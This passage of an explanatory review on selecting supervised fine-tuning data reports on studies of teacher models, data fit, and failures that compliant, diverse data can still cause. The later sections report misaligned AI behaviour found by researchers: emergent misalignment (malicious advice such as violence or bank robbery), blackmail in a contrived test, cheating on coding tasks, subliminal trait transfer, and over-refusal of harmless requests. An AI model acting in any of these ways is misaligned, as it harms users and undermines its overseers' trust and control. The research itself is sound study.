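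Response ratio was the most reliable predictor. The bin with the highest ratios generally had the lowest perplexity by a clear margin, and its judge scores were among the highest for both models on both datasets. But judge scores overlapped heavily between bins, so most of the evidence comes from perplexity.

Similarity between prompt and response also looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle bin did better than the most similar one. The distribution of the highest-ratio examples offers an explanation:

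| Similarity bin | Share of highest-ratio examples, Natural Instructions | Share of highest-ratio examples, FLAN |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar | 18.9% | 30.9% |
| Middle | 32.4% | 49.2% |
| Most similar | 48.7% | 20.0% |

In both datasets, the similarity bin that looked best also had the most high-ratio examples. The same explanation doesn't work for word rarity, because on FLAN the bin with the rarest words had 52.5% of the highest-ratio examples but not the lowest perplexity.

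To separate the effects of response ratio and similarity, Necula and colleagues did 24 more training runs. In half, they removed the bin with the highest ratios and sorted the remaining examples by similarity. In the other half, they removed the most similar bin and sorted the rest by ratio. For Qwen on FLAN, once the high-ratio examples were removed, the most similar bin did best instead of the middle one. Removing the most similar examples hardly changed the results for ratio. The researchers conclude that response ratio may be the more fundamental cause.

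That comparison is somewhat lopsided because the first step removed all the highest-ratio examples, while the second left about 80% of them. It isn't surprising, then, that the results for ratio barely changed. The success of the most similar bin after the first removal also suggests that similarity has some value of its own.

Response ratio may work because SFT mainly teaches a model to predict responses, and high-ratio examples contain more response per training token. In the high-ratio bin of Natural Instructions, the median prompt had 134.5 tokens and the median answer had 9. In the other two bins, the median prompt had 162.5 tokens and the median answer had 1. At these medians, a million tokens would include roughly 63,000 answer tokens from the high-ratio bin and 6,000 from the others. On FLAN, the figures would be about 358,000 and 26,000. Although the bins had the same token budget,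 the model learned to predict far more text from the high-ratio bin. The result is useful to a developer with a fixed token budget, but it doesn't show that high-ratio responses are better per token.

The study used one random seed, a 10% sample of each dataset, and only the early part of training. Its clearest outcome, perplexity, can also mislead, since LIMA's responses improved while its loss on held-out examples got worse. Similarity is only a rough proxy for compliance because it mostly reflects topic. The answer "positive" fully complies with a request to label a review, but its embedding may be quite unlike the prompt's. The study measured neither compliance nor semantic diversity directly, so it can't show that response ratio explains their effects.

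### Consistent style

Rewriting the long responses may have helped partly because it gave them all one style. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) studied two parts of style: a response's form, such as sentence structure, punctuation and layout, and how predictable its content is given the instruction. It paired the same instructions with human-written responses, a language model's rewordings of those responses, and answers the model wrote from scratch. Rewording made the form more uniform, and writing from scratch usually made the content more uniform as well.

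They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 407 of LIMA's instructions and CodeLlama-7B on 944 coding questions. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of a sample of the responses.

| Training responses | LIMA: helpfulness | LIMA: win rate of trained model | Coding: helpfulness | Coding: problems solved on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 3.86 | 1.9% | 3.29 | 26.6% |
| Reworded by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.79 | 3.6% | 3.44 | 29.8% |
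| Written by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.91 | 5.7% | 3.32 | 31.0% |
| Written by Llama-2-13B | 3.29 | 6.2% | 1.85 | 26.4% |

The responses in the first three rows are similarly helpful, and the models trained on them improve as the style becomes more uniform. The Llama-2-13B row shows that consistency couldn't make up for bad answers in coding. On LIMA's instructions, however, the least helpful responses produced the highest win rate. The judge there was Llama-3-70B, a newer model from the same developer as Llama-2-13B, so a shared style may have raised that win rate. The answers written from scratch were also more predictable to a pretrained model, which could explain some of the benefit the paper attributes to consistency.

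SCAR is a small model that scores examples for consistent style and quality. OLMo-7B scored 5.4% on AlpacaEval after training on 10,000 examples that SCAR chose from a collection of 320,000, while the official version, trained on the full collection, scored 3.9%. On mixed synthetic data for open-ended requests, choosing the longest responses worked about as well as SCAR. Li and colleagues point out that responses from one source were consistently longer, so selecting by length also selected for a style. On coding data in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had written every response, SCAR typically led other methods by only 1 to 3 points.

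Data can have a consistent style and diverse content. LIMA combined the two, and *From Macro to Micro* found a benefit from varied response tokens even with a single teacher. But a diversity score based on response embeddings might be higher for data that mixes styles, even though the mixture is a disadvantage.

### Stronger models aren't always better teachers

If style matters this much, a training set's value should depend heavily on its teacher, the model that writes the responses. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, had models from several families answer the same 100,000 instructions and fine-tuned five small base models on each set of answers. They scored each trained model by averaging its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate and its Arena-Hard win rate. Larger models were often worse teachers than smaller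 ones from the same family. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every base model, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than Llama 3.1 405B.

GPT-4 was an especially poor teacher. On another 100,000 instructions, a 4-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.7% when trained on GPT-4's answers, 14.9% with Gemma 2 9B's, and 16.2% with Qwen2.5-72B's. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's shorter answers lowered its scores from the judge. Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 also ranked last of the seven teachers in that test on the length-corrected win rate alone.

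Their own explanation is compatibility between the teacher's responses and the base model. They propose a score that combines the two:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

Here *r* is the average score that a reward model gives the teacher's responses, *L* is the base model's average loss on them, and β, set to 3, controls how much a high loss counts against the teacher. CAR's rank correlation with the trained models' results averaged 0.89 over the five base models. The reward score alone reached 0.87, so adding compatibility helped very little. The choice of reward model mattered far more, since one of the three tested reached only 0.57. Average response length had a correlation of 0.59.

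The teacher model's influence makes some of the evidence on compliance harder to interpret. For example, it may explain much of the gap between the results of AutoIF's two training sets.

### Responses that fit the model

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* provides stronger evidence for compatibility, because it compares different responses to the same instructions. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, describe GRAPE, which takes several responses to an instruction and keeps the one that the model to be trained already finds most probable:

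$$y^* = \arg\max_{y}\; p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$$

They tested it on about 350,000 instructions from the training data of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, another open model. Each instruction had at least two responses. The table shows the average score over tests of chat, knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

| Responses used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least probable | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
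| Random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Most probable (GRAPE) | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| All available data, 4.5 times as many examples | 33.2 | 26.9 | 42.4 |

The order is the same for all three models, as the theory predicts. In a separate experiment on maths, logic and coding, with responses filtered for correct answers, the responses GRAPE selected beat those from the strongest teacher, Llama 3.1 405B, by 2.7 to 13.8 points.

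GRAPE doesn't fully separate fit from length, because the probability of a whole response shrinks with every token. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 0.001, while for a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each it is about 0.00003. Taken literally, a rule that picks the most probable response would choose the short one, even though each token of the long one is more predictable. Averaging over tokens would avoid this.

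Selecting for fit also has a limit. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on solutions from an already fine-tuned version of the same base model, average scores were 4.3 to 7.4 points lower than with the original training data. They attribute the drop to less diverse solutions. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the base model Gemma 2 2B learned best from its own instruction-tuned version. Its developer had trained that version much more extensively, so the base model probably had more to learn from it.

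IFD is used to choose among examples with different instructions, while GRAPE chooses among responses to one instruction. The two could therefore be used together, even though selecting for high IFD favours responses that are hard to predict and GRAPE favours those the model is already likely to produce. For example, a developer could keep a difficult maths problem and pick the correct solution to which the model gives the highest probability.

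### Different subjects, different rules

Even for one kind of model, the best selection rule depends on the subject. In *InstructDiff*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (January 2026) compared many simple rules on four sets of 10,000 examples. Each rule selected a tenth of the set, or a fifth for code. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and Llama-3-8B on the other subjects.

| Rule | General instructions | Maths | Medicine | Code |
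|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8 | 25.8 | 46.8 | 40.8 |
| Longest responses | 7.0 | 18.8 | 38.9 | 43.0 |
| Highest response ratio | 6.1 | 23.3 | 40.1 | 42.1 |
| Lowest entropy | 7.0 | 29.8 | 37.7 | 42.7 |
| Highest entropy | 4.5 | 21.6 | 57.0 | 40.6 |
| InstructDiff | 7.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 45.1 |
| Full set | 4.9 | 27.1 | 53.1 | 43.0 |

Compared with random selection, choosing the longest responses nearly doubled the score on general instructions but lowered it by seven points on maths. On medicine, it left the model nine points worse than before training. Choosing examples with a high response ratio followed the same pattern, so the October 2026 result probably doesn't apply to every kind of data. The two studies also set different budgets, since the InstructDiff experiments fixed the number of examples, not tokens.

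Entropy here measures how uncertain a model is about each next token. InstructDiff first trains the model briefly on a random tenth of the data, then computes how much this changed its entropy on each example:

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}$$

The rule discards the examples whose loss rose or fell the most, then selects those with the lowest Δ*H* from the rest. In maths, the brief training made the model less certain on the selected examples. In general instructions and medicine, it made the model only slightly more certain on them. The rule did well in all four subjects, although choosing the examples with the highest entropy narrowly beat it in medicine.

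InstructDiff also selects different data depending on which model it uses. Two Qwen models shared over 60% of their selections and two Llama models shared around 40%, but a Qwen and a Llama model shared at most 20%. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 25.7 and 26.3 when trained on maths data selected using Llama models, about the same as with random data, and 30.8 when the data was selected using a larger Qwen model. A training set that works well for one family of models may therefore be no better than random data for another.

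### What predicts results across models

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) looked for more general patterns. They carried out 1,070 training runs with 12 base models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten English datasets. The main comparison used ten of the models, 1,000 examples from each dataset and 12 benchmarks.

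The best predictor of improvement was low perplexity, meaning that the base model already predicted the training data well. This fits the GRAPE results. Average length correlated only modestly with improvement. Similarity in meaning between a training set and a benchmark had a correlation of just 0.112 with improvement, which was not statistically significant, although maths data did help with maths and code data with code. LIMA was not substantially better than Alpaca, even though it is carefully curated and its responses are about three times as long.

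The datasets' effects varied considerably between models. Two datasets could have similar effects on one model and conflicting effects on another. Models from the same family responded more alike, regardless of their main training language.

With only ten datasets, it is hard to separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of other differences between them. The FLAN examples made most scores worse, and many of them have very short answers, which can have high perplexity because the model has little preceding text to help it predict them. Perplexity is also less useful for choosing examples within a dataset. In the InstructDiff experiments, the examples with the lowest perplexity beat a random selection on general instructions, maths and medicine, but those with the highest perplexity also beat it on general instructions and medicine. Harada and colleagues didn't measure compliance or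 diversity within the training sets, so their results don't show how much either would add once perplexity is known.

### What a fair test has to hold fixed

To test the effect of compliance fairly, researchers could have one teacher write several responses to each instruction, then put a compliant response in one training set and a non-compliant response of about the same length in the other. They would train the same base model on each set for the same number of steps, and check that the sets have similar numbers of response tokens and total tokens. They should also compare the base model's perplexity on the two sets, since the compliant responses might be easier to learn.

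If every word limit is a maximum, compliant responses will be systematically shorter than non-compliant ones, and matching the two by length becomes almost impossible. Including minimum lengths, or testing other kinds of constraint separately, would avoid this.

To test diversity, one teacher would answer both a narrow and a wide range of instructions, with similar response lengths and numbers of constraints in each set. *From Macro to Micro* comes fairly close, but its teacher was also the main judge. A better judge would be unrelated to the teacher and stay the same throughout, with programs checking whatever they can. The test would also need several random seeds and at least two families of base model, because a gain in one family may not carry over to another.

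Matching by length can remove part of a real effect. If a user asks for five reasons and the response gives two, the response is shorter because it doesn't comply. Keeping only pairs of equal length will leave out many such failures, so it makes sense to report the results both with and without matching.

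## What can a compliant and diverse training set still teach wrongly?

SFT makes every token of a response more probable, so a model can learn anything its training responses have in common, including their factual assumptions, the kinds of requests they fulfill and the teacher model's habits. Compliance and diversity scores can miss all of these. If 5,000 responses on cooking, law and travel all meet their constraints but also flatter the user, both scores will be high, and the model will probably learn to flatter.

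### Facts that are new to the model

A false statement, such as the wrong date for the ice rink, can pass both measures. Training on true statements can also make a model less accurate if the facts are new to it.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S many times, with different examples in the prompt, and grouped the facts by how reliably it answered. Then they fine-tuned the model on one group at a time, always with the correct answers, and tested it on other questions.

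| Before fine-tuning, the model's most probable answer was | Test accuracy, training stopped early | Test accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Never right, though random samples sometimes were | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Never right, and neither were random samples | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned the unknown facts (the last row) much more slowly than the others, which is why stopping early limited the damage. In runs that mixed known and unknown facts, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

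$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |*D*| is the size of the training set, and the two *N*s are the numbers of known and unknown facts in it that the model has learned so far. If half the facts are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and a model that has learned both halves should score about 36.4%. Removing the unknown facts prevented most of the drop in score from long training, and lowered the score very little when training stopped early.

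Fine-tuning on new facts can make a model forget old ones, probably because the new facts interfere with similar ones it already knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a model that invented cities with realistic names were in Greece, and it began to misplace real cities such as Milan. When they used random identifiers instead of names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts.

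In the main experiment, half the training facts were unknown to the model, and its accuracy on facts it had known fell by about 15 points from its peak. Penalising the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself cut the drop to about 2 points. On 15,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, the same penalty cut the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7. Measured from the start of training, the drop from ordinary SFT on Alpaca was only 2.6 points. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that mixing old facts back into the data is a less complete remedy.

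Developers can also remove unfamiliar claims from the training responses. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,468 crowd-sourced examples. The researchers tested the base model, Qwen3-4B, on each factual claim, then had another model rewrite the responses without the claims Qwen3-4B couldn't recall, which were about a fifth of all claims. When the trained model wrote biographies, evidence supported 56.2% of its claims, compared with 36.0% after training on the original responses. But it refused 252 of the 500 requests instead of 4, and the number of supported claims fell by half. Becker and colleagues describe the change as a more cautious policy rather than better recall.

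Measures of compliance and diversity don't detect facts that are new to the model being trained. An accurate biography of an obscure composer fully complies with a request for one, and selecting for diversity may favour obscure subjects. Scores that use the model's probabilities, as GRAPE does, are more likely to detect new facts, because whether a fact is new depends on the model.

### Requests that the model should refuse

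A compliance filter can discard refusals that developers want to keep, such as a refusal to write a phishing email. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested how many refusals a training set needs. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus a small number of safety examples. A reward model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful).

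| Added safety examples | 50 | 150 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 2.16 | 1.48 | 0.57 |
| Spread evenly over types of harm | 2.13 | 1.32 | 0.53 |
| Spread evenly, refusals only | 2.07 | 1.19 | 0.53 |

The score was 2.37 with no safety examples. The number of examples mattered most, and diversity helped mainly at intermediate sizes. Too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests, which Pham and colleagues measured with questions like how to kill (stop) a Python process.

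A diversity score could reveal a missing type of harm if developers computed it on the refusals alone. The gap would barely change the score for the whole set, because 150 refusals make up less than 1% of the examples.

### Safety lost through harmless data

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B gave more unsafe responses to harmful requests after fine-tuning on school maths problems, film reviews labelled by sentiment, or code. The effect was stronger when the data also contained some harmful examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that harmless fine-tuning raises the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in standard dense models.

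Several explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken safety training could all be true. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response and a small part of the model's weights, so later training can easily overwrite it. The content of the new data and its similarity to the safety training data also seem to matter.

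A toxicity filter can't find these examples, because they contain no toxic text. A compliance check would pass a correct maths solution. A low diversity score might make a developer suspicious of a set with only maths problems. But Alpaca covers a wide range of subjects, and the model that Pham and colleagues trained on it without safety examples still gave many harmful answers.

### Emergent misalignment

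In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The requests didn't ask for flaws, and the responses didn't disclose them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence to make money quickly. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the effect did not occur in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

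The model's original rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that it was about 20% on eight questions chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that training on bad advice also produces it. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with one set of correct answers and other sets of incorrect ones. Models trained on the incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, while models trained on the correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

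The correct and incorrect sets contain the same questions, so any diversity score computed on the instructions would be identical for both. A strict judge with enough subject knowledge could detect the wrong answers, but a checker that tests only explicit constraints would miss them. Security flaws are even harder to detect, because working code with a hidden weakness does what the user asked.

Wang and colleagues then varied the share of bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took 75%. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) found that as little as 10% incorrect data harmed GPT-4o, and that models came close to the original model's safety only when at least 90% of the data was correct. These studies used different data and tests, so neither establishes a share of errors that is safe in general.

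### When narrow training stays narrow

Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure and secure code, twice each, and compared the results on 240 prompts. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code in both runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed the effect in one run, and the rest showed it in neither. GPT-4o again became misaligned.

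Stopping training earlier usually prevented the misalignment, because models in the affected runs had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before it appeared. This didn't work for models trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 of which became misaligned early in training. But many of the test prompts concerned harm and safety, so part of that result is just the models doing what they were trained to do.

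The format of the data matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the same content in another format, for instance turning bad medical advice into code that returns the same advice. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. A fine-tuned model also gave more malicious answers to prompts that were closer to the training data in the original model's internal representations. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73. This figure was calculated on groups of up to 20 prompts, at the model layer where the correlation was strongest, so distance would be a much less reliable guide to any single prompt.

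It is less clear how easily good data reverses the effect. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 secure-code examples almost eliminated it in GPT-4o. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found similarly quick recoveries in other models, but traced them largely to a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. Once the lengths matched, the models could again switch between the two behaviours.

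### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from training data with no apparent connection to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then removed any output that wasn't a correctly formatted sequence and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student started as a copy of the same model, without the instruction about the animal. A control student was fine-tuned on numbers the model had written without being given a favourite animal.

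With Qwen2.5-7B, students often named the teacher's favourite animal as their own more than the control did, but they named it less for dogs, elephants and tigers. The effect was larger for politicians. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, compared with about 78% for the student whose teacher favoured him. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 4B than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Having the teacher write chess moves instead of numbers generally weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

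The training may have changed more than Qwen's preference. When asked for a favourite animal, Qwen gave a valid answer about 99% of the time before the training and only about 50% of the time afterwards.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends on the training method. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by freezing its weights and training small matrices added to them. A setting called the rank determines the size of these matrices. Traits usually transferred best at an intermediate rank, and they didn't transfer when the researchers trained all the weights.

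Transfer also required similar conditions in training and testing. At one rank, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) as in training. Without a system prompt, the rate was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Llama 3.1 showed no effect. These results cover only open models. The original study found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

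Compliance and diversity scores are of almost no use here, because every number sequence meets its format requirements and a simple classifier could barely distinguish the sequences of a panda-loving teacher from the control's. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random trait example above a random control example, was 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50. Yet *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovered the teacher's instruction from such data, even when the student didn't adopt the trait. The data can therefore contain a trace of the teacher, but detecting it takes a purpose-built method.

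### Replacing responses instead of removing them

Experiments on Google's Gemini models suggest that less artificial traits can also pass from teacher to student. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through other stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions behaved very similarly in tests of misaligned choices, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on coding tasks. Most of the safety-relevant traits the team examined therefore seem to come from pretraining and SFT together. The team cautions in its 2026 post that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

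A follow-up post from Google DeepMind reports that when SFT causes an unwanted trait, removing the training examples that show it often works surprisingly poorly. The team studied three traits: doubting that the year is 2026, resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario, and expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly says the model is wrong.

Researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's training data and varied which model had written the responses. Training on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro produced both the doubts about the date and the blackmail. Training on OLMo's original responses, which two other models had written, largely did not. Negative emotion depended little on which model had written the responses.

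The team then changed the responses to small groups of prompts. For date doubts, they chose the 734 prompts where either teacher's response mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either response involved roleplay. The same pattern held for both traits:

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | OLMo's responses | Trait appears |
| OLMo's responses | Gemini's responses | Trait disappears |
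| Removed | Gemini's responses | Trait remains |

Removing the prompts leaves the model with no example of how to respond to them, so it may generalise from the rest of Gemini's responses. Replacing the responses gives it a different example to follow. A compliance score wouldn't help to choose between the two teachers, because both can summarise a document correctly. Measuring prompt diversity wouldn't help either, because the prompts are the same.

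The team considered several explanations for why filtering fails. The remaining responses may contain versions of the trait too mild for a filter to detect. The model may infer from all the responses together what kind of assistant would write them, and adopt that assistant's other traits. The trait may also come from subliminal learning, from the choice of prompts, or from pretraining alone.

Pretraining can't be the whole cause of the date doubts and blackmail, because changing only the responses changed the behaviour. Subliminal learning is an unlikely cause, because it usually requires a teacher and student that started from the same weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not. The results don't settle whether the rest of the effect comes from mild examples or an inferred character.

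The blackmail result is also less specific to roleplay than the table suggests. Nearly every change the team tried affected blackmail, and using Gemini's responses for just 89 of the 10,000 prompts was enough to increase it, so roleplay may be only one of many causes.

### Filtering OLMo's data

In related experiments, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B itself on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its SFT data. They studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they scored every example by how much it seemed to contribute, using an LLM judge and several methods based on the model's activations or gradients. They then removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, trained again, and compared the result with removing the same number at random.

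Targeted removal was generally no better than random removal, except for refusals. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples described feelings or concerns as valid, yet removing 10% of the data did not reduce how often the model did this. Deleting all the bold markers from the training set didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

Rosser and Lee offer two possible reasons. SFT may teach these behaviours through faint signals spread across all the data, or the model may have learned them before SFT, which brings them out by making the model act as an assistant. They favour the second explanation, because OLMo had already been trained on a lot of assistant-like text, and training on coding problems alone produced most of the same behaviours. When they started from an earlier version of OLMo that had been trained on less of this text, filtering worked somewhat better.

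The small scale of Rosser and Lee's experiments may affect their results. They used LoRA, and only 49% of their trained model's responses scored above zero on a test of whether it gave usable answers as an assistant, compared with 98% for the published OLMo model. They may have partly measured how consistently the model acted as an assistant.

Filtering can work well when the bad examples are distinct. A separate test used a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on all of the data gave a misalignment rate of 18.7%. Removing half the data at random lowered the rate to 13.9%, while removing the half that an LLM judge scored as worst lowered it to zero. The judge correctly identified 97.3% of the bad examples.

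### A student that didn't inherit censorship

A student model doesn't always inherit its teacher's traits. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids or softens politically sensitive topics. Their July report, *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, also promotes finance models made by CTGT, the company they work for.

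To measure censorship, they paired each question about China with a similar one about another country, such as a question about the Great Leap Forward famine with one about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four LLM judges from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100 for censorship. On 76 political pairs, DeepSeek's answers scored 45.45 points higher on the China questions than on the matched ones. The gap was −1.39 points for the student and +0.43 for the original GPT-OSS-120B, so there was no sign that the student had inherited the censorship.

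This evidence is useful because the teacher was a real model with a strong trait, rather than one that researchers had given an artificial preference. But it covers only one trait and one narrow subject, and the teacher and student came from different model families, where subliminal learning would not be expected. Gemini's traits did pass between models with different starting weights, but the prompts in that case were much broader and some responses directly touched on dates or roleplay. A student trained on DeepSeek's answers about history or politics might well have learned to avoid the topics DeepSeek avoids.

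### Testing for these failures directly

The most direct check is to test the model on subjects the training data doesn't cover, before and after fine-tuning. The tests should include factual questions the model used to answer correctly, harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Testing several saved versions from the same training run can also show when a problem began.

A single overall misalignment score doesn't show which behaviours fine-tuning has changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which behaviours had changed. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models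 on harmless responses to the same prompts, and those models showed almost no emergent misalignment. Without such controls, a developer can't tell whether the responses caused a change or any fine-tuning on those prompts would have caused it.

Rare behaviours require many tests. If a model misbehaves independently in a fraction *p* of its responses, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* responses is

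$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A developer needs about 300 responses to have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, and about 3,000 if it occurs 0.1% of the time. These numbers hold only if the test prompts can trigger the behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on a mixture of good and bad data could look almost entirely safe on standard questions but misbehave in settings that resembled the bad data. Some of the tests should therefore resemble the training data in format and context.

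That finding also complicates using good data as a remedy. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that adding selected safe examples, equal to as little as 5% of the data, consistently reduced emergent misalignment. A developer who does this still needs to test the model in settings that resemble the original data.

Testing the teacher takes much less compute than training a student. In one set of experiments on subliminal learning, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the strength of a preference in the teacher explained 73.8% of the variation in how the teachers ranked by transfer to their students. If a teacher has a strong trait, that is a reason to check the student for it, though the CTGT result suggests that the student won't always have it.

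If the student does have the trait, the developer can train a second student on another teacher's responses to the same prompts. If the second student lacks the trait, the trait probably comes from the first teacher's responses. The developer can then replace that teacher's responses to the most relevant prompts, which worked for two of Gemini's traits where removing the prompts had not.
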